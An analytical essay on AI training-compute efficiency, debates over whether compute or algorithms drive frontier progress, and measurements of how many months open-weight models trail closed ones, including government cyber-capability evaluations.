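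Pilz, Heim and Brown combine these gains in a simple model. A developer invests i dollars in training compute. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which produces both the access effect and the performance effect. On a graph of performance against investment, the two effects are the same movement of the curve, seen as a shift to the left (access) or upwards (performance).

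Suppose a leader spends 100 units on training, a smaller company 10 and a hobbyist one, and a capability takes 100 units to train at today's efficiency. Only the leader can reach it. When efficiency has risen tenfold, the smaller company can reach it too, but the leader's budget now buys as much training as 1,000 units would today. After another tenfold rise, the hobbyist can reach it, and the leader's budget buys the equivalent of 10,000. All three eventually get the old capability, but the leader can always do ten times as much training as the smaller company. This is why Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to keep discovering new capabilities first even as the old ones spread.

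The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves accuracy very little and anybody can match the best. A ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice-controlled device that recognises only a fixed list of commands and gains nothing from understanding rarer words. The field as a whole has no ceiling in sight, but particular capabilities may well have one, and followers can catch up with the leader on those and stay level.

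The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, developers can use only models they have trained themselves, and all developers share equally in efficiency gains. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Some leaders also design their own chips and keep their algorithms secret. But anyone can use a powerful model once its developer has published the weights.

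Equal sharing can fail even when everybody knows the same methods, because some methods work better at a larger scale. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These runs were tiny by today's standards, so extrapolating from them is risky. But if the pattern holds, a published idea can help the leader more than the follower who copies it. Distillation has the opposite effect, and the model doesn't include it.

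### How fast the compute requirement falls

Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. It includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms, but not from cheaper chips, which add roughly another 1.3× a year in operations per dollar. Estimates range from about 3× to 60× a year.

The lowest of these comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, who compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises it, the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7× reduction a year, which people round to 3×. The data predate reasoning models and exclude post-training.

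Ho and colleagues got a higher figure in 2025 from the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they looked at families of models that differ in size but share a training recipe, and found an average of 0.168. They then calculated b for each leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability each year with e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, less compute.

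The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. The central estimates for the three Llama generations are 4×, 5× and 20×, and Ho and colleagues put the whole range at 1× to 50×. Including the distilled models they had left out changed the main result only to 5×.

They also tried a more direct method, finding the first model to reach a given capability and then looking for later models that reached it with less compute. The median improvement was 10× a year, but the results ranged from 2× to 400×, and they thought the method unreliable. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that implies progress of 5^12, or more than 200 million times. The comparison of o1 with R1 has the same flaw. A tenfold saving in just over four months would be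 more than 600× a year, but part of the difference may be because OpenAI had not tried to economise.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks the direct method is better because it needs fewer assumptions and can use more models. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he applied it to models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index (5, 10, 15 and so on), he picked out every model that had reached the score with less training compute than any before it, and fitted a line through them. The median slope was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

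The average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, which had a slope of about 30,000× a year. The slope was that steep partly because Grok 3, the first model to reach that score, had used an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it a week later with far less. Without Grok 3, the slope is still about 3,000×. Without the score of 45, the same weighted average is about 25×. Scher's own forecast was more cautious than his headline figure, at about 20× a year with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

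Scher also checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute and performed better. At 60× a year, a tenfold saving should take about seven months, so the pair fits that rate, although both models come from a single company that is unusually good at making such savings.

The most detailed objections came from Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors on the 2025 paper. He first argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models whose makers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher left both out and got 44× for the weighted average and 16× for the median, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other points are harder to answer. Later developers have had more chance to tune their models to the benchmarks, and test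 questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use, so counting only training understates the total. Even so, Shah agreed that 3× was too low.

There is some evidence for slower progress. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. They estimated the best score developers could get on six benchmarks from a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether newer models beat it. The old limits held up well on four of the six, but kept rising in mathematical reasoning. If compute requirements were falling 20-fold a year for all capabilities, the limits should have risen on nearly every benchmark. The fastest progress may therefore be concentrated in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check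 the answers and R1's kind of training works best.

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He adds that his guess might vary from day to day. For recent years, 6× to 20× a year seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, though this range describes benchmark scores and part of the improvement comes from distillation.

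### The forecasts for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after about 3.8 × 10^24 operations of training. Scher and Shah each forecast the least training compute needed to score 65 a year later. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a 20-fold fall. Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23, a fall of nearly 13-fold, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

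Nobody can settle this on the original scale, because Artificial Analysis no longer uses it. Early in 2026 it replaced several of its tests with harder ones, and the best models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported. In June it changed the tests again to give more weight to agents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 4 September, 25 days before the forecasts fell due, it dropped a science test on which models had stopped improving and added harder material. By November, Raschka was recording scores from version 5.0.

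The closest evidence comes from Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from Alibaba. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported in August that it had scored 52 on the index, one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters. At the start of that year, the best models in the world had scored no more than 50, on easier tests. Qwen 3.8 27B is therefore almost certainly better than the model that Scher and Shah started from.

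But a small model isn't always cheap to train. A common rule puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens. If it used as many for this one, and if all 27 billion parameters are used in every step, training took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. That is only slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp needed and well above Shah's interval. Another model may have reached the same level with much less compute, since many recent designs use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. On this evidence, the level became much cheaper to run within a year, but it is unclear whether it became 13 or 20 times cheaper to train.

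### A worked example

Suppose a leader first reaches some capability with a training run of 10^26 operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have now passed roughly this size. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a follower needs 10^26 / r^t operations after t years. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has to wait until r^t equals 10, which takes log 10 / log r years.

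| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Wait if the follower's compute also grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months | 8 months |
| 20× | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months | 6 months |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months | 5 months |

The cost after two years depends heavily on the assumed rate. If the leader's computing bill was $100 million and chips improve by 1.3× a year, a follower would pay about $6.6 million at 3×, $1.6 million at 6×, $150,000 at 20× and $16,000 at 60×. The last figure is hard to believe, because at 60× a year somebody should be able to match R1 in January 2027 with about 10^21 operations, fewer than the academics used for RoseTTAFold. Progress may be that fast for one good year, but probably not for two.

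The rate matters much less for the wait, particularly if the follower is also buying more chips. The last column assumes that the follower's compute grows fivefold a year, as compute for the largest training runs has, and the waits then range only from five to ten months. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed by four months in 2026, but a short lag like this is weak evidence of how fast algorithms are improving, because the follower may simply have more compute than before.

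Governments that regulate by training compute face the larger of the two uncertainties. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, accepts the whole range of 3× to 60× a year and notes that a legal threshold has to come down as the compute requirement falls. A threshold that covered every model with this capability in the first year would have to be nine times lower two years later if the requirement fell 3× a year, and 3,600 times lower if it fell 60× a year.

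The leader also improves while the follower catches up. If training efficiency grows 6× a year, a follower with a tenth of the compute reaches the leader's old level after 15 months. By then the leader's methods are also ten times as efficient and, if its compute has grown fivefold a year, it can do a training run about eight times as large. Its next model could be trained with the equivalent of nearly 80 times the original compute.

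## What advancing the frontier depends on

In the example above, the leader's next model gained about eightfold from a larger training run and tenfold from better methods. Those proportions were assumed, and the real ones determine who can lead. If new capabilities come mostly from compute, the developer with the most chips will reach them first, and a follower with enough money can overtake it. If they come mostly from ideas, a smaller company with good researchers has a chance of leading. Attempts to measure the proportions have given nearly opposite answers, partly because outsiders have to guess how much compute the leading companies use.

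### The case for compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, make the best case for compute. They work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and they collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. They fitted the equation

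ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log C + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is the score, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is the training compute. The term δ depends only on when the model came out, so it captures the effect of methods that spread through the whole field. The term ν depends on the developer and represents its "secret sauce", and ε is what remains for the individual model. The left-hand side, the log-odds, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores are harder to move.

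The estimate of β was 0.79, which means that ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%. Any other term of size δ has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). Shared progress between the first and last periods had the same effect as 7.5 times the compute. Some developers differed by more than that, with Microsoft getting as much from its compute as small developers would have got from 60 times as much. DeepSeek's advantage over small developers was 2.3-fold.

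Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model at the start of the period with the best at the end, and did the same for the smallest models that could score at least 15%. The last five rows give rounded changes in log-odds.

| | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| From | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) | Flan-UL2 (16.6%) |
| To | GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
| Training compute | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
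| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Effect of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of the developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effect of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold, enough on its own to raise the score by more than it actually rose. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which explains the −1.3. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's, rounded to 80–90% in the abstract. On a mathematics benchmark, the share was about 75%. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute, and that progress at the frontier may slow if compute stops growing so fast.

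For a fixed score, methods mattered far more. The compute needed to reach 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. (Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate it, so even the 50-fold figure leaves out the cost of a teacher.)

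The result for the frontier depends on compute figures that may be wrong. The figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations, 40 times the 10^26 mark that the largest known runs have now passed. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain and repeat the analysis without them. In that version, DeepSeek-V3 is the best model, and compute still contributes most, 1.5 compared with 0.7 for shared progress. But their formula counts all of V3's parameters, although V3 uses only a small fraction of them on any one token. The formula gives V3 about 6 × 10^25 operations, about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3.

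By Epoch AI's figure, compute grew only fivefold between Llama 2 and V3, which lowers its contribution to about 0.6, slightly less than that of shared progress. A proper answer would require a new regression, because the same formula affects other models too. β is also uncertain. It was only 0.47 among the 61 larger models from major developers, which by the same conversion makes shared progress worth about 50 times the compute rather than 7.5 times.

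### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Even a good idea may be of little use to a developer without much compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small Transformers, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to do equally well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements, including the switch from the older LSTM design, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for untested methods, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain at this small scale.

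They suspected that the rest appeared only in larger training runs, so they modeled the gain as a function of compute, f(C). A new method needs C / f(C) operations to match what the old method achieves with C. If f is constant, the method reduces compute by the same proportion at every scale. For most improvements f seemed constant, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the run and, by extrapolation, reached about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

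The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting mistaken advice about how to use training compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on making models larger. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that the amount of training data should grow as fast as model size. Following the old advice did little harm in small training runs but wasted more and more compute as runs grew.

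The gains that Gundlach and colleagues could identify come to 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 2023. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the corrected balance of model size and training data a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. On this account, much of the apparently steady flow of inventions is the growing benefit of two old ones, as developers use them in larger training runs each year.

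The experiments also indicate how much this hurts small followers who use the same methods as the leader. On the figures Epoch AI quotes, ten times the compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.6. A developer with ten times its rival's compute therefore gets a performance lead that would have required about 26 times the compute if both had used the LSTM.

The experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and Epoch AI objects that applying the results at 10^23 means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. An online comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many techniques in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, such as a compressed form of the model's working memory. Epoch AI also thinks better training data explains a large part of the gains. In the year before its essay, capabilities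 had improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by methods that help only at larger scale.

Frontier models have also become more expensive to run. In a companion paper, *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson found that running the best available model on a benchmark costs 3 to 18 times more each year, while the cost of a fixed level of performance falls. So developers at the frontier have to pay for ever larger models and longer reasoning to show what their systems can do, and so do customers who want to benefit from them.

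### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In late 2026 the leading companies published some of the figures that outsiders had been guessing at. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, the loss is

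L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

A perfect predictor would score zero. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he wants companies to agree on limits based partly on this number.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It covers the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

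Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly any better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from post-training. He also passes on a concern that the later sudden drop in perplexity might be a measurement artefact, since the sample of code was small. He doubts this, probably rightly, because OpenAI's models also became much more capable in 2026.

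Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, also published the company's model losses and warned that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. His comparison of OpenAI's models, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reproduces in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), illustrates this limitation. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

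| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no improvement in pre-training. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 did but was the weaker model. Anthropic made a similar but smaller gain across three versions of Claude Sonnet from June 2024 to February 2025, with scores rising from 130 to 140.5 while the loss stayed at 0.279.

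Anthropic's losses then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one run. In a passage that Willison quotes, Ethan Mollick reports hearing from Anthropic that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also well below 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. But Anthropic expected future models to be much bigger.

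### Period, measure and data

Some of the disagreement between Kaplan and the MIT study comes from the dates. The study covers the end of a period when the main way to get a better model was to pre-train a bigger one. Its data stop in March 2025, and it leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because nobody knew how much compute they used while answering. Its last "best model" is therefore GPT-4.5, which o1 had already beaten on Anthropic's index. Mertens and colleagues report that adding the reasoning models makes frontier progress less dependent on compute, though compute is still the largest factor.

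The two sides also mean different things by compute. The MIT study counts the operations in the final training run. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, so OpenAI could train a better model than GPT-4.5 in a smaller run. But OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because the new methods required many experiments. Kaplan likewise calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, and much of this is not counted in the figure for a single run.

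So ideas could drive the frontier even if only companies with a lot of compute can find them. But the accounts conflict about 2023 and 2024, which both cover. Mertens and colleagues attribute the whole rise in the best scores to compute, while Anthropic and OpenAI made large gains with hardly any improvement in pre-training loss. The companies' figures deserve more weight here because the companies know what they trained, while the MIT team had to rely on estimates that look much too high. Kaplan's claim also has limits, because he is arguing against a cap on pre-training loss and his wording, "most" Claude models, allows for a few much larger runs.

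METR's finding doesn't settle the matter, because loss falls both when a developer trains a bigger model and when it finds a better method. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that both happened. On this view, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years' worth of research and spare chips within a few months. The seven-fold acceleration would then partly be OpenAI catching up to where it should already have been. Capability scores sped up much less, which is consistent with this view.

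Comparing when each company's models began to improve faster is more useful for separating the effects of ideas and compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, separates the companies and finds that only OpenAI's models sped up that year. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, but only in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have reached Anthropic later.

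If so, one idea changed the pace of each company that mastered it, and Anthropic took far longer to master it than the two weeks it supposedly needed to reimplement o1's method. Coding agents may instead explain the change at Anthropic, if they had begun to speed up its research by late 2025. The data are too sparse to rule this out.

### Money without ideas, and ideas without money

If the MIT study is right, a follower that can buy as many chips as the leader should be able to draw level using only published methods. Scale-dependent gains help it, because published ideas are worth more in large runs. The disclosures of 2026 make catching up this way look less likely. If the leader's unpublished methods improve sixfold a year, which is within the range of estimates for catch-up progress, a follower whose methods are one year out of date needs six times the leader's compute to match it, and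 a follower two years out of date needs 36 times. If the leader's run takes 10^26 operations and costs $100 million, the follower's would cost $600 million or $3.6 billion. A very rich company could afford the first and might just manage the second, but either would only bring it level with the leader. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

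If Kaplan is right, a follower with good ideas and few chips no longer needs an enormous final run to reach the frontier, and a run of under 10^26 operations is within reach of many companies and most governments. But the follower still lacks the compute to find out which of its ideas work, because some of the most valuable ones show little of their benefit in small experiments. Someone who had compared the Transformer with the LSTM only in tiny runs would have seen a useful improvement but would have had little reason to expect a 77-fold one.

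Small training runs can show that some ideas work. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, came to prominence in a public contest to train a very small language model as fast as possible on eight chips. It also worked at large scale, where Z.AI used it to train GLM-4.5 and Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2. A follower with little compute can do best by pursuing ideas like this, which help about as much at every scale, or by aiming at a narrow capability. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on mathematics problems, developers' own methods mattered somewhat more than on the general exam, and the efficiency of individual models varied 186-fold, versus 41-fold on the exam.

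## How far followers are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model on 3 December 2026. Other measurements from the same year range from six weeks to ten months. Much of that spread comes from the choice of test, and some comes from how people define "behind".

### Looking back and looking forward

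The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the level that the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the level that the leader has now. If L(t) is the leader's capability at time t and F(t) the follower's, the backward-looking lag b and the forward-looking lag f are the values that satisfy

L(t − b) = F(t) and F(t + f) = L(t).

Test scores and release dates are enough to calculate b. Calculating f requires forecasts about models that nobody has built yet, so published lags are nearly always backward-looking.

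A follower's lag can be measured as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, or as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. If both improve steadily, the two lags are equal only if they improve at the same speed. Suppose the follower is six points behind, the leader gains 24 points a year and the follower gains 12. The leader was at the follower's current level three months ago, but the follower will need six months to reach the leader's current level.

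Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a real example of followers improving faster than leaders. It uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and favours open models, says that open models lag by about 4.4 months on this measure and that closed models' horizons are 1.74 times as long. Open models' horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models take 4.4 months to lengthen their horizons by a factor of 1.74, so Mozilla's lag is backward-looking. Open models would take only about three months to do the same, which would be the forward-looking lag if both trends held.

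Model capabilities also improve in jumps, which makes the lag harder to measure. One solution is to set thresholds on a benchmark, such as every five percentage points, and measure the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each one. DeepSeek's R1 was the first open-weight model to pass several thresholds, 4.3 months after o1-preview became the first closed model to pass them. A single release can also pass thresholds that closed models first reached at very different times. This method can't give a lag for the newest capabilities because no open-weight model has matched them yet.

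Raschka measures each model's lag by counting the days back to the first publicly available closed model that matched its score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three of those models were less than two months old, so it looked as if Moonshot had nearly caught up.

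The essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimates Kimi K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at 155.5. That falls between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which gives a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The score has a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores from May, the bottom of that interval is about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the top is about level with GPT-5.5, from late April. The lag could therefore be about three to seven months.

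Claude Mythos Preview was further ahead. Anthropic had announced it on 7 April but shared it only with selected partners, and published its score only on an internal version of the index. The essay converts that score to 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166, and extends the trend lines to estimate when Chinese developers would reach it. Moonshot's line reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, Z.AI's on 31 December, and the line for the best Chinese models overall on 7 March 2027. Measured from 7 April, these forward-looking lags are 8.6, 8.8 and 11 months.

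The estimates of five and nine months differ partly because they measure the lag from different starting dates. When Kimi K3 appeared, 3.3 of Moonshot's 8.6 months had already passed and 5.3 remained. The rest of the difference is harder to explain because trend lines fitted to a handful of models are not very reliable. The 90% interval for Moonshot's date runs from 7 November to 22 February.

By December 2026, at least one open-weight model had very probably matched Mythos Preview, though the evidence on general capability is indirect. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 160 on ECI, a point below the estimate for Mythos Preview. On the index that Raschka uses, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo reached the level of Fable 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro reached that of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scores 166 on ECI (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October, 6.6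 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and two months ahead of the forecast. Moonshot's trend line was apparently too pessimistic, unless K3.1 Pro does better on Raschka's index than it would on Epoch AI's.

As of July, open-weight models had not caught up in computer security, the field Mythos Preview was known for. AISI, the British institute, tested Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20. But Kimi K3 did complete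 the whole network attack once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do it. The lag is therefore shorter when measured by whether a model can do a task at all than by how reliably it does it.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August. In September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which states that models as capable as Mythos Preview at building exploits (code that makes use of a flaw) "have now arrived". Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open-weight rivals, but it also has an interest in not admitting that they have caught up.

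The best independent evidence is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier of June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest network. No open-weight model had reached Mythos 5's level before, and K3.1 Pro did so even though Moonshot had measured and deliberately reduced its ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

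### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

AISI's earlier comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), is the most carefully described of the cyber measurements. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for someone technical with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier, and GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier.

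The other test was the 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, and because a model may stall because it lacks general persistence rather than security skill. The networks also had no active defenders.

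The open-weight models were cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, so that level of capability had become about 45 times cheaper by the time V4-Pro reached it. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

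Epoch AI has a version of its index that covers only security tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry reported that GLM-5.3 scored highest on it among open-weight models.

| Date | Method | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (models from January to September) | AISI, internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, average on ECI | 3 months |
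| Spring 2026 | Clock method, nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Spring 2026 | Clock method, eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, average on ECI since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, METR time horizons | about 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
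| October 2026 | Barry, security version of ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days (177 for the best American model) |
| December 2026 | AISI, three new simulated networks | about 4 to 5 months, from the release dates |

It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that it narrowed between 2025 and July 2026 and has stayed about the same since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows it falling on the main Artificial Analysis index, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. But by the clock method, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. R1 came out less than a month after V3, so the trend depends heavily on the choice of starting point.

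Epoch AI's two averages don't settle the question either. In October 2025 the average gap was seven points, about the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 at the time. By the following May, Epoch AI had revised its scores and those two models were only 2.7 points apart, so points from different versions of the index are not comparable. The May average of four months also looks short compared with the gaps between individual models. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. The same calculation for Kimi K2.5, in January, gives nearly six months. These scores have wide error bars, which Epoch AI may have allowed for in its average.

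### Why the figures can mislead

Followers can train for the tests that people watch. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Claude Fable 5, which was released two months earlier. On Epoch AI's broader security index, however, Z.AI was six or seven months behind.

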